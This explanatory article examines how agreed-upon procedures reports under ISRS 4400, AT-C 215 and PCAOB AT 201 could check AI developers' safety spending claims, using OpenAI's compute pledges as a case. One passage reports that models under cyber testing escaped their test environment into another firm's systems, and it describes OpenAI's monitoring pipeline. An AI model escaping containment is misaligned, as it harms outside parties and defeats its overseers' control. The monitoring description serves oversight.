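# Agreed-upon procedures reports on AI developers' safety spending

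## Safety spending claims and the reports an accountant can give on them

In an agreed-upon procedures report, an accountant lists specific checks made on a set of figures or records and the result of each. The accountant and the client agree on the checks, and the report gives no opinion on whether the figures are right. Lenders and grant-makers commonly use such reports, for instance to find out how a recipient spent its money. An AI developer could commission one on its safety spending, which is roughly what it spends to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or unintended behaviour.

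AI developers publish figures on how much they devote to safety. Investors, regulators and prospective employees may rely on those figures, but hardly any of them can inspect a developer's books or data centres. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do. Outsiders therefore have reason to want the figures checked, but there is no accepted definition of safety spending to check them against.

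Two claims by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how much depends on the definition. Both give a figure of 20% and concern compute (processing time on specialised chips), not money. A claim about a share of compute is still a claim about a large part of the budget. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the spending of three AI companies and found that compute made up between 57% and 70% of each company's expenses.

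### OpenAI's pledge of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. It said the team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models.

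The team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from a half-dozen anonymous sources that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more between rounds, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

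daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, gives a later figure of 1–2% of compute for the team's share. How that compares with the pledge depends on OpenAI's total compute, which the summary does not give. If the total had quadrupled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would equal 8% of the old one, still far short of 20%.

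OpenAI probably did not deliver the compute it promised, though the evidence comes from anonymous accounts and no outsider has published the allocation records. It is harder to say exactly how much it failed to deliver, and when. One of Kahn's sources said the company never set clear metrics for the 20%. The team did not know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last arrangement, a team with 1% of the compute in its first year would have been on schedule.

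The pledge was also unclear about who would use the compute. OpenAI promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. Kahn's sources described what the Superalignment team received, but a company defending its record could count related work by other teams, and a checker would have no firm basis in the 2023 wording for rejecting that. OpenAI also did not explain "secured", which might mean only chips already running or might include capacity under contract for later years.

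### OpenAI's monitoring estimate of August 2026

The other 20% comes from a post of 18 August 2026 in which OpenAI explained why it had slowed some of its model development. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its risk framework. Part of its response was a new system for monitoring models as they work.

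The system has several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text the model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and review the model's actions and any available reasoning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", but said it varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

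OpenAI requires the monitoring for only some uses of its models. It must cover evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as the company's Sol model. For Astra, it must also cover all inference with tools. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. This matters when counting the overhead as safety spending, because a cost that customers reimburse is not much of a sacrifice by the developer.

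### Why the two figures cannot be compared

The 2023 pledge has a fixed base. Twenty percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a set quantity, to be used over four years, and it shrinks as a share of the company's total each time the company acquires more chips. The 2026 estimate has a base that moves with use:

- 2023 pledge = 0.20 × compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years
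- 2026 monitoring cost in a period ≈ 0.20 × monitored inference compute in that period

A hypothetical developer uses 10,000 units of compute in a year, including 1,500 for inference that it monitors. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for that inference, it takes another 300 units, or about 3% of everything the developer uses. The developer could truthfully publish either "20%" or "3%" for the same work. Neither figure would represent its total safety spending, because monitoring doesn't include alignment research or most security work.

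People who repeat a figure also sometimes leave out part of its denominator. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". Readers would probably think the pledge covered four years of future purchases, a far larger commitment than OpenAI made.

### What surveys and audited accounts disclose

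The *AI Safety Index* draws on a company questionnaire as well as public documents, but the responses don't give comparable figures for safety staffing. The questionnaire asks each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once, under their primary team. Five companies returned it, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but left out the headcount.

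None of the questions in that part of the survey covers money or compute, and neither is among the index's 37 indicators. OpenAI nevertheless cited a sum in its answer about keeping advanced AI controllable. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial $25 billion commitment to curing disease and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". It is unclear whether any of this counts as the developer's safety spending, because the money is the foundation's and OpenAI's answer gave no split between medicine and AI.

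Audited company accounts are checked much more thoroughly, but not for how much was spent on safety. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole fairly present the company's position and results under an accounting framework, such as US generally accepted accounting principles. This involves testing, among other things, whether a cloud provider's bill is real and is recorded in the right period and under the right heading. These headings are broad, such as research and development or general administration, and no accounting framework defines a safety expense. An auditor can therefore be satisfied with a $5 billion compute total without asking whether a given hour of chip time went to safety research or to a new product.

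Anthropic, whose founders have presented it as a safety-minded developer from the start, is a useful test case because it recently disclosed its finances to investors. The cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, links Anthropic's legal form to its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This duty governs how directors make decisions but doesn't set a budget for safety.

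The cost figure that commentators took from Anthropic's filing is for compute and infrastructure. It was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment in November added the third quarter, for which the research firm Sacra gives a figure of $9.863 billion in its company profile, *Anthropic*. Sacra notes that the figure includes spending beyond serving customers. Safety research uses the same kinds of chips, so it is presumably included in the total. Sacra lists no separate safety cost, but confirming that the filing has none would require checking every note to the financial statements in the latest version. Anthropic was still revising the filing in mid-November, when it submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Interim figures in such a filing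 are also normally unaudited.

Other published breakdowns also don't show safety spending separately. Epoch AI could separate spending at Z.ai and MiniMax into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and a remainder, because both companies had to release detailed financial documents when they sold shares in January 2026. Z.ai spent $183 million of its $312 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. These categories don't distinguish a run that tests a model for dangerous abilities from a run that makes it better at coding.

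In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If that is right, a developer may want the same spending to look modest to shareholders and generous to everyone else, and leaving "safety spending" undefined makes it easier to present it both ways.

### Who takes part, and what each kind of report gives

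Suppose a developer publishes a total and backs it with a safety spending schedule, its list of the costs it counts toward that total. The developer is the *responsible party*, the one who answers for the figures being checked. The accountant or firm that checks them and signs the report is the *practitioner*. Whoever hires the practitioner is the *engaging party*, which could be the developer, or a funder or regulator that wants its own check. The *intended users* are the people or bodies that the practitioner expects to use the report. A developer that hires its own practitioner is both the engaging party and the responsible party. Users should know when this is the case, because the engaging party has a large say in what the practitioner looks at.

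Practitioners offer three kinds of report, which differ mainly in how much *assurance* they give. Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on sufficient evidence, that is meant to raise users' confidence in some information.

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not a guarantee. American standards call the equivalent work on subjects other than financial statements an "examination". The practitioner decides what evidence is necessary, gathers enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion. For a safety spending schedule, the opinion would be that the developer prepared it, in all material respects, in accordance with a named set of criteria.

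A review gives limited assurance. The practitioner does less work, mostly questioning management and looking for inconsistent numbers, and then reports in negative form that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the schedule needs material correction. This conclusion is much weaker than an audit opinion because a practitioner who checks less has fewer chances to notice problems. Readers who skim may mistake it for an audit opinion.

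An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The practitioner carries out the checks on the list and reports a *finding* for each, a factual result that another practitioner doing the same check should also reach. One procedure might be to compare the salary total on the schedule with the payroll records for the same staff and months. The finding is that the two amounts agree, or that they differ by $40,000. A mismatch is called an *exception*. The practitioner leaves readers to judge whether $40,000 matters, whether the schedule as a whole is fair, and whether comparing salaries with payroll was worth doing.

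An examination would clearly serve outsiders better, but the need for a "named set of criteria" in the opinion is the obstacle to getting one.

### Suitable criteria

Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure or judge a subject, such as the accounting rules for a company's profit. A practitioner may give assurance only where the criteria are suitable. Two standards list what makes criteria suitable, and their lists overlap heavily. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. AT-C 105 is the American Institute of CPAs' section on the concepts common to attestation engagements.

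| Characteristic | Meaning | "Safety spending" with no further definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance (both standards) | The criteria bear on the subject and, in ISAE 3000, yield information that helps intended users decide | Doubtful. Spending measures effort, and a user who wants to know whether a model is safe learns little from it |
| Completeness (both) | Information prepared under the criteria omits nothing that could reasonably affect users' decisions | Fails. Nothing settles whether security, content filters or monitoring belong in the total |
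| Reliability (ISAE 3000) or measurability (AT-C 105) | The criteria allow reasonably consistent measurement; ISAE 3000 specifies consistency between different practitioners in similar circumstances | Fails. One accountant could count a training run that makes a model both more useful and better behaved in full, and another could leave it out |
| Neutrality (ISAE 3000) or objectivity (AT-C 105) | The criteria are free from bias | Fails if the developer draws the boundary to reach a total it likes |
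| Understandability (ISAE 3000) | Intended users can understand the resulting information | Weak. The shifting meanings of "20%" show how easily readers go wrong |

The criteria must also be available to the intended users, so a definition that stays in an internal memo will not do.

A developer could address these problems by writing a proper definition of safety spending, since ISAE 3000 allows criteria that an organisation develops for itself. Practitioners may normally presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law, or issued by a recognised expert body after an open process, but they have to assess an organisation's own criteria case by case. A precise enough rule could meet the requirement for reliability. For example, the headcount question in the *AI Safety Index* counts each person once, by primary team, which should give different checkers much the same answer. But the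 rule loses some completeness, because it counts an engineer on a product team who spends two days a week on safety as zero. A developer choosing between this rule and the opposite one would also know in advance which gave the bigger number, so neutrality is probably the hardest characteristic to secure while each company writes its own definition.

An agreed-upon procedures engagement avoids the problem because current standards do not require suitable criteria for it. A practitioner can report that the salaries of 40 named employees agree with payroll records without deciding whether those employees do safety work. The developer makes that judgment when it draws up the list, and readers decide whether to accept it.

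As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an agreed-upon procedures report on a safety spending figure, though private ones may exist, since practitioners often restrict these reports to the parties involved. Neither of OpenAI's 20% posts came with an accountant's report. An agreed-upon procedures report would not have required new records at OpenAI, which by Kahn's account already had a quarterly compute budget and a process for extra requests. A practitioner with access to the underlying records could have listed the chip-hours the Superalignment team received each quarter and compared them with the compute OpenAI held in July 2023, without deciding what the pledge meant.

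## What the international and American standards require

Accountants outside the United States commonly carry out these engagements under ISRS 4400, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues. American practitioners mostly use AT-C 215, from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The choice of standard affects whether the practitioner must be independent of the AI developer and what warnings the report includes.

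### Findings without a conclusion

The current international standard is the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), which applies to engagements whose terms were agreed on or after 1 January 2022. The IAASB's web page *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)* attributes the revision to growing demand for agreed-upon procedures reports, particularly to hold recipients of funding and grants to account. The standard covers both financial and non-financial subjects. Its examples include spending claimed from a funding programme, greenhouse gas emissions and lottery draws, so a practitioner could also use it for headcount or chip-hours.

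Under paragraph 6, the practitioner does not gather evidence to express an opinion or an assurance conclusion "in any form". A practitioner who wrote that a safety spending schedule "appears reasonable" would therefore be in breach, even without giving a formal audit opinion.

Paragraph 13(f) requires findings to be "capable of being objectively verified" and excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations. "The employee on line 12 does safety work" would qualify as a finding only if the procedure specified which record to check it against.

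Paragraph 30 requires the report to have a title that shows what kind of report it is, and to identify the subject matter, the purpose, the responsible party, and the ethical and quality-control rules the firm follows. The report must also state that the engaging party has acknowledged that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose. It must describe the procedures in enough detail to show their nature and extent, and give the findings from each, with details of any exceptions.

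The practitioner must include a disclaimer, which in the IAASB's model wording reads "We make no representation regarding the appropriateness of the agreed-upon procedures." A well-known firm's signature therefore does not show that the firm thought these were the right checks. The practitioner must also state that additional procedures might have brought other matters to their attention. For example, if a developer counts the same cloud bill under both "evaluations" and "security", and no procedure compares the two headings, the report could list no exceptions despite the double counting.

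Despite these disclaimers, ISRS 4400 requires practitioners to understand an engagement's purpose and to refuse the engagement if they know of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for that purpose.

The standard includes a model report on a company's purchasing, in which the practitioner adds little to the facts. The practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts, identifies the 37 worth more than $25,000, and compares the price in each with the amount the company paid. The amounts differ for 26 of them. Management attributes this to a rise in sales tax, and the practitioner records that explanation without endorsing it. The company had not put one contract, worth $65,000, out to bid. Management says this was because of an emergency, and the practitioner leaves the reader to judge whether that is a good excuse.

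### Clear wording in place of criteria

Under paragraph 22(c) of ISRS 4400, the practitioner may accept an engagement only if they can describe the procedures and findings "objectively, in terms that are clear, not misleading, and not subject to varying interpretations". The standard sets this condition instead of requiring criteria, which it does not mention in its conditions for accepting an engagement or in its list of what the report must contain.

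The guidance gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of a procedure that is unlikely to meet this condition. Some readers would take "review" to mean a limited assurance engagement, and people disagree about what is reasonable. A procedure to "determine whether the costs are safety-related" has much the same problem. Comparing each cost centre on the schedule with a list in an appendix avoids it, because anyone with the two lists would get the same answer.

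The parties can also replace a judgment with a number. The guidance lists "material" as a word open to interpretation, but it allows the parties to agree on a threshold for exceptions and write it into the procedure. The threshold in one of the IAASB's model reports is $100, so the practitioner reports only payments that differ from the contract by more than that.

When a law or regulation prescribes a vague term that the parties cannot change, the practitioner can ask the engaging party to include a definition in the report. For example, if a regulator ordered developers to commission checks on their "safety expenditure" without defining the phrase, the report could define it. That definition would apply only to that report, and another developer might choose a different one.

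### How the American standard lost its criteria requirement

American practitioners did not always have this option. *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019), by the accounting firm EY, compares the old and new rules. Under the earlier version of AT-C 215, the responsible party had to prepare the subject matter in accordance with suitable criteria. The practitioner had to request a written assertion that the responsible party had done so, and disclose in the report if the party did not provide one. The intended users, whom the old rules called "specified parties", each had to take responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures, and the practitioner had to restrict the report to them.

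To prepare a safety spending schedule, the developer would have needed a written definition of safety spending that qualified as suitable criteria. Each investor or campaign group that wanted to use the report would also have had to accept the procedures as sufficient. The report could not have been issued for the general public.

In a March 2017 letter to the IAASB, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board still defended the criteria requirement, supporting agreed-upon procedures on non-financial information as long as the criteria were suitable and available to the intended users (AICPA, 2017). Later that year it proposed a separate service, "selected procedures", with looser rules. In July 2018 it proposed loosening AT-C 215, and in December 2019 it adopted the change as SSAE 19, which governs reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. SSAE 19 removed the criteria requirement and no longer requires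 practitioners to request an assertion, users to take responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures, or reports to be restricted in use.

The reasons were mostly practical. On the assertion, *Changes Ahead for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (Bresler and Doyle, 2021) explains that a responsible party may be unable or unwilling to evaluate the subject matter for itself. It adds that government agencies often dictated the procedures but were reluctant to take responsibility for them. Grant Thornton's *AICPA issues standard on agreed-upon procedures* cites the problems that arose whenever the procedures changed or another user joined partway through.

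The old conditions also left demand unmet. According to EY, companies that could not meet them went without an accountant's report, bought a consulting report that only they could use, or paid for a more expensive examination. One of EY's examples of what the new rules allow is similar to a safety spending claim. A large company wants to report to all its employees on progress towards its diversity hiring goals, but could never get every employee to agree to the procedures. The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) gives the example of a landlord who commissions a report on maintenance costs for tenants and no longer needs their agreement before they can use it.

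In place of the old conditions, the engaging party must acknowledge in writing, before the practitioner issues the report, that the procedures are appropriate for their intended purpose. The practitioner must warn readers that the procedures may not address everything of interest to them or meet their needs, and that readers are responsible for deciding whether the procedures suit their purposes. This warning was unnecessary under the old rules because every intended user had already accepted the procedures.

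EY (2018) had opposed this route in its comment letter on the AICPA's proposal, warning that a practitioner might unwittingly agree to procedures that the engaging party had designed to produce biased results. EY preferred a new kind of engagement and wanted to bar the title "agreed-upon procedures" unless all the specified parties had agreed to the procedures, but the AICPA kept the title. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets standards for government auditors, called the changes to AT-C 215 reasonable and generally in the public interest (GAO 2018).

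EY's objection is serious when a developer hires a practitioner to check its own schedule. "Agreed-upon" suggests that the people relying on the report had a say in the procedures, but only the practitioner and the developer now need to agree. Under SSAE 19 they can also keep developing the procedures during the engagement. That helps when nobody knows at the start how the developer codes its costs, but it also gives the developer a chance to press for narrower procedures once it sees where the exceptions are.

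The 2018 draft kept part of the old approach. It would have ruled out a general-use report, meaning one that anyone may use, if the criteria were unavailable to users or suited only a few of them (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). EY's summary of the final standard has no such exception and describes the restriction as optional. More amendments may follow. The AICPA consulted on changes to AT-C 215 in 2026, according to its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). It presented them as conforming amendments to keep the section consistent with its wider revision of the attestation standards.

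### The rules compared

| | AT-C 215 before SSAE 19 | AT-C 215 since SSAE 19 | ISRS 4400 (Revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable criteria for the subject matter | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Written assertion from the responsible party | Practitioner must request it and disclose if there is none | Optional | Not required |
| Who accepts the procedures | Every specified party takes responsibility for their sufficiency | Engaging party acknowledges that they are appropriate for the purpose | Engaging party acknowledges that they are appropriate for the purpose; other users may do so too |
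| When the parties settle the procedures | Before the engagement, with later amendments possible | At any time before the practitioner issues the report | In the terms of engagement; changes need amended terms |
| Who may use the report | Specified parties only | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts it as local law allows |
| Practitioner's disclaimer about the procedures | Compulsory, about their sufficiency | Optional, about their sufficiency | Compulsory, about their appropriateness |
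| Warning to readers | None about misunderstanding the report | Procedures may not meet readers' needs, and readers must judge this for themselves | Report may not be suitable for another purpose |
| Independence | Required | Required | Not required by the international ethics code; the report states the position |

A practitioner may issue a general-use report but does not have to. ISRS 4400 suggests that practitioners consider restricting a report where outsiders are especially likely to misread the findings or where the findings involve confidential information. Both are likely with safety spending, since the records would cover individual salaries and chip capacity. Practitioners also have to consider their own liability, and CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, still calls the older American form the "gold standard" for risk management. A developer that wants to publish its report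 should therefore discuss general use with the practitioner before signing the engagement letter.

### Independence

The AICPA requires independence because, according to its 2017 letter, it is commonly believed in the United States that an independent accountant's findings are more credible. The requirement is narrower than for an audit or examination. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the practitioner only has to be independent of the responsible party. If a charitable funder hired a firm to check a developer's schedule, the firm would have to be independent of the developer but not of the funder.

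The international ethics code requires objectivity, which means not letting bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence compromise one's judgment. It has no independence requirements for agreed-upon procedures, though national rules or a contract may impose them, or the parties may adopt them voluntarily. The practitioner must state in the report which independence requirements they complied with, or that there were none. A firm that had advised a developer on how to build its safety budget could therefore check its schedule of safety spending under ISRS 4400, if no other rule prevented it and the firm could remain objective. The report would state that no independence requirements applied, but a hurried reader could easily miss that sentence.

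The developer's financial auditor is an obvious candidate for this work because it already knows the ledgers. The IAASB says in its guidance that readers may assume the auditor is independent for this job as well. It suggests the auditor could agree to follow the independence rules for financial audits, in which case the report would say so.

SSAE 19 also raised concerns about independence because it lets practitioners help write the procedures they will later perform. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's ethics division saw no real threat, because the engaging party must also judge that the procedures are appropriate. That is reassuring when the engaging party is a funder or regulator, but much less so when it is the developer, because then nobody outside the accounting firm and the developer has considered the procedures.

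### The older standard for public companies

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and other developers may do the same. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies. When it started work, it adopted many of the AICPA's existing standards, including the 2001 rules on agreed-upon procedures, which are now the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*.

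AT 201 is still in force. The PCAOB's agenda page, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, covers events up to November 2026. It confirms that the remaining standards from that period continue in effect, substantially as adopted, and lists no project to replace AT 201.

A developer's voluntary safety spending report probably wouldn't fall under the PCAOB's AT 201 just because the developer's shares are listed. The PCAOB says its standards are for audits of public companies and registered broker-dealers, and a voluntary report is neither kind of audit. This is not certain, because the AICPA's board says its own standards are for companies that are not public issuers. In practice, though, the AICPA's rules are used in the securities markets. EY's 2018 letter, for example, refers to AICPA guidance on agreed-upon procedures for asset-backed securities. AT 201 would apply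 if a regulator, a contract or the terms of engagement called for PCAOB standards. A practitioner using AT 201 must refer to the PCAOB's standards in the report, so readers can tell which rules applied. A separate PCAOB standard covers accountants' letters to the underwriters of a share sale, which also report on specific checks.

If AT 201 did apply, most of the old obstacles would return. The practitioner must be independent, the specified parties must agree to the procedures and take responsibility for their sufficiency, and only those parties may use the report. Others can become specified parties after the work is complete, but they too must accept the procedures. The subject matter must allow reasonably consistent measurement, and the criteria must meet the conditions in the PCAOB's companion standard, *AT Section 101*.

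The criteria requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, because AT 201 allows the practitioner to state the criteria within the procedures. For a salary, the criterion could be "agrees with the payroll record". The restriction on use is harder to overcome, and it would prevent a developer from offering the report to the public as support for its claim.

Under AT 201, practitioners who learn of something outside the agreed procedures that significantly contradicts the subject matter should also include it in the report, a safeguard that readers of a safety spending report would value. ISRS 4400 leaves more to judgment, so practitioners who come across signs that the information is misleading must decide what action is appropriate.

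### Where the definition goes

Even with the criteria requirement dropped, someone has to decide which costs count as safety spending and go on the schedule. The procedures have to refer to that decision in terms any practitioner could apply, so the definition ends up in the wording of the procedures, often as a list of teams or cost codes.

Take a hypothetical developer whose engineers each cost $500,000 a year. It has 60 engineers on safety teams, who log 80% of their hours to safety projects, and 200 on product teams, who log 25%. It could write the salary procedure in either of these ways:

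- *By team.* Compare each name on the schedule with the membership list of the safety teams, and the cost shown with payroll. The schedule comes to 60 × $500,000 = $30 million.
- *By hours.* Recalculate each engineer's cost as salary multiplied by the share of hours logged to safety project codes. The schedule comes to (60 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.25) × $500,000 = $49 million.

A practitioner could perform either procedure and find no exceptions. Both reports would be accurate and comply with the standards, even though one total is more than 60% higher than the other. The difference comes entirely from a choice on which the practitioner expresses no view.

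A practitioner performing an examination would have to assess the developer's definition of safety spending, but one performing agreed-upon procedures has to object only if they become aware that the procedures are inappropriate. A developer that engages the practitioner itself can therefore choose the definition that gives the larger total, and the practitioner may have no grounds to refuse unless the choice is plainly misleading.

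The developer does, however, have to commit to a definition, which appears in the report. For instance, a practitioner could not have agreed to a procedure that relied on the undefined word "secured" in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. OpenAI would first have had to specify what the word covered.

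## Deciding whether to commission or accept the engagement

Practitioners give no view in the report on whether the procedures were the right ones, so they can best protect readers before the work starts, when they can still insist on changes or turn the job down. The commissioner has to decide whether it can get the answer it needs from this kind of report and who should hire the practitioner.

### The practitioner's conditions

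Paragraph 22 of ISRS 4400 sets the conditions for accepting the engagement. These were new in the 2020 revision, according to *ISRS 4400 Revised Agreed Upon Procedures Engagements*, a summary by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA. The engaging party must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose. The practitioner must be able to describe the procedures and findings clearly, expect to get the information the procedures call for, and have no reason to expect a breach of their ethical rules or of any independence rules that apply.

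Access to information is the condition most likely to cause trouble with an AI developer. Accountants routinely examine payroll records, but a developer may refuse to show anyone its chip capacity or cloud contracts. If a procedure depends on records the developer won't release, the practitioner should decline that procedure at the outset.

Paragraph 21 concerns the purpose of the engagement. The same procedures can suit one purpose and not another. Comparing 40 salaries with payroll is a sensible way to help a funder check whether the developer paid the people on its schedule, but a poor way to show the public that the developer "invests heavily in safety". A practitioner should therefore get the purpose in writing before discussing procedures.

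The engagement partner, who is responsible for the job within the firm, also has to consider the client's honesty. According to the IAASB, accepting the engagement may be inappropriate if the partner doubts management's integrity enough to affect the work. Finding that management had kept two versions of the same schedule would probably raise that much doubt, though a missed safety pledge usually wouldn't.

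### Warning signs in a safety spending figure

The IAASB gives three examples of facts that suggest the procedures are wrong for the purpose: someone chose them to bias the users' decisions, the subject matter is unreliable, or assurance or advice would serve the parties better. A practitioner who knows of such facts must refuse the engagement unless the parties agree to different procedures or a narrower purpose that resolves the problem.

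Suppose a developer's safety spending schedule totals $120 million, with $30 million in salaries, $20 million in grants to outside researchers and $70 million in compute. The compute figure is 35% of a $200 million bill for a shared cluster, and the 35% is an executive's estimate.

**Bias.** The developer proposes to check the salaries and grants but not the compute. The practitioner could then report no exceptions even though 58% of the $120 million total went unchecked. The omission may be innocent, since payroll costs less to check than chip logs, and the IAASB's example is about procedures *intended* to bias. Evidence of intent might be an email asking to drop the compute check because finance can't support the estimate, or a press release, written in advance, describing the whole $120 million as "independently verified". If the practitioner finds either, they should refuse the engagement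 unless the developer restores the compute check or limits both the report and its publicity to the other $50 million.

The same test applies after work begins, because the acceptance conditions also cover procedures that the parties add or change later. If the developer asks to remove a check just after it turned up exceptions, the practitioner must reconsider whether the remaining procedures suit the purpose. The practitioner may also list the removed check in the report and explain the removal, though ISRS 4400 does not require this.

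The underlying records can be reliable even without an agreed definition, but the weak point in this schedule is the 35% share used to calculate compute. A practitioner could compare that figure with the executive's memo and report that the two agree, but this would show only that both documents contain the same guess. If the true share were 20%, compute would come to $40 million and the schedule to $90 million.

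A practitioner would have grounds to refuse if, for example, staff filled in the whole year's timesheets shortly before the engagement, the developer relabelled training runs as safety work after publishing its total, or finance can't reproduce the schedule from the ledger. But the decision also depends on the engagement's purpose. A board that suspects its timesheets are unreliable could reasonably hire a practitioner to find out by comparing them with other records.

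Another service may suit the parties better. A developer that can't list what it counts as safety spending needs advice, and intended users who want to know whether the total is fair need assurance. The practitioner can find out what the users want by reading their correspondence with the engaging party, or by asking the engaging party to show the users the planned procedures and a draft report. A letter from an investor asking whether the developer spends "enough" would be a clear sign that findings alone won't satisfy that investor.

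Applied strictly, this warning sign would rule out almost every report meant for the public, since assurance would nearly always serve outsiders better. But a firm can't offer assurance without suitable criteria, so the practitioner also has to ask whether the findings would be useful by themselves. They would be useful to a funder whose analysts will work through them. The practitioner should refuse the engagement if its only purpose is to persuade the public that the spending total is right.

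### Who should hire the practitioner

According to the IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors all use agreed-upon procedures reports, and under ISRS 4400 any of them could be the engaging party. The choice of engaging party affects what the practitioner checks and whether anyone outside hears about bad results.

A *developer* that commissions the report agrees the procedures with the firm and receives the findings. Unless it has promised to publish the report, it can withhold one with many exceptions, so the reports that outsiders see will tend to be the clean ones. The firm also has an interest in being hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that auditors may feel their future work depends on favourable findings even when their current fee does not. Softening the findings in a procedures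 report is hard because another firm could repeat the check and get a different answer, so the pressure is more likely to affect which checks the firm agrees to.

The *board*, or a foundation that controls the developer, can order management to open the records. It would agree the procedures and could receive the full report before management could edit it. Directors want to know whether management's figure would survive scrutiny, but they also want to protect the company's reputation, so they are better placed to check the figure than to publish the findings. OpenAI's directors may have another reason to check. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. The most important, in the group's view, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when making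 safety and security decisions. It is unclear whether checking a safety budget counts as such a decision.

An *investor* has most influence before it invests, when it can write the procedures into the investment agreement. The practitioner can then compare the planned work with the agreement. The report would normally go to the investor and perhaps the developer. The investor wants an accurate figure for its own decision, but once it owns shares it has little reason to publicise exceptions that would lower their value. Small investors will rarely be able to get such a clause.

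A *regulator* could require the same procedures of every developer, which would make the reports much easier to compare. In one of the IAASB's model reports, a regulator is the engaging party and the only intended user, so the public would see the findings only if the regulator released them. A regulator has an incentive to choose checks that it can defend and apply uniformly, which may favour costs that are easy to count. If it makes the developer sign the engagement letter instead of signing it itself, the developer has to acknowledge that procedures it didn't choose are appropriate.

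An outside engaging party needs a contract or legal power that gives the practitioner access to the developer's records. It can also have the practitioner ask the developer for written statements about those records. The developer and an outside party can share the role, because ISRS 4400 allows more than one engaging party and lets other users agree to the procedures. A voluntary report would probably be most credible if a large funder or a board committee signed the engagement letter alongside the developer, and the developer promised in advance to publish the report whatever the findings. The developer could still pay for the engagement. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, regulator-run funds or an industry levy instead, but say there is little evidence on how well these work.

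### When to ask for independence

American practitioners must be independent of the developer, so whether to require independence is mainly a question for engagements under ISRS 4400. A commissioner should ask for it whenever the developer hires the firm and outsiders will use the report. The IAASB suggests that practitioners consider raising independence themselves, based on the engagement's purpose, the parties, the procedures and the firm's other work for those parties.

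The request has to name the rules for judging the firm's independence. AUASB's *Basis for Conclusions ASRS 4400 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020), in which Australia's standard-setter explains its version of the standard, notes that practitioners had no criteria for determining whether they were independent for such a job. An engagement letter that asks only for "an independent firm" leaves the same gap, which the parties can fill by adopting the rules for financial audits. They might also cap the share of the firm's annual fees that comes from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically set this threshold at 10% or 15%.

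A board that wants a private comparison of its schedule with the ledger often does not need the firm to be formally independent, as long as the board knows about the firm's other work for management.

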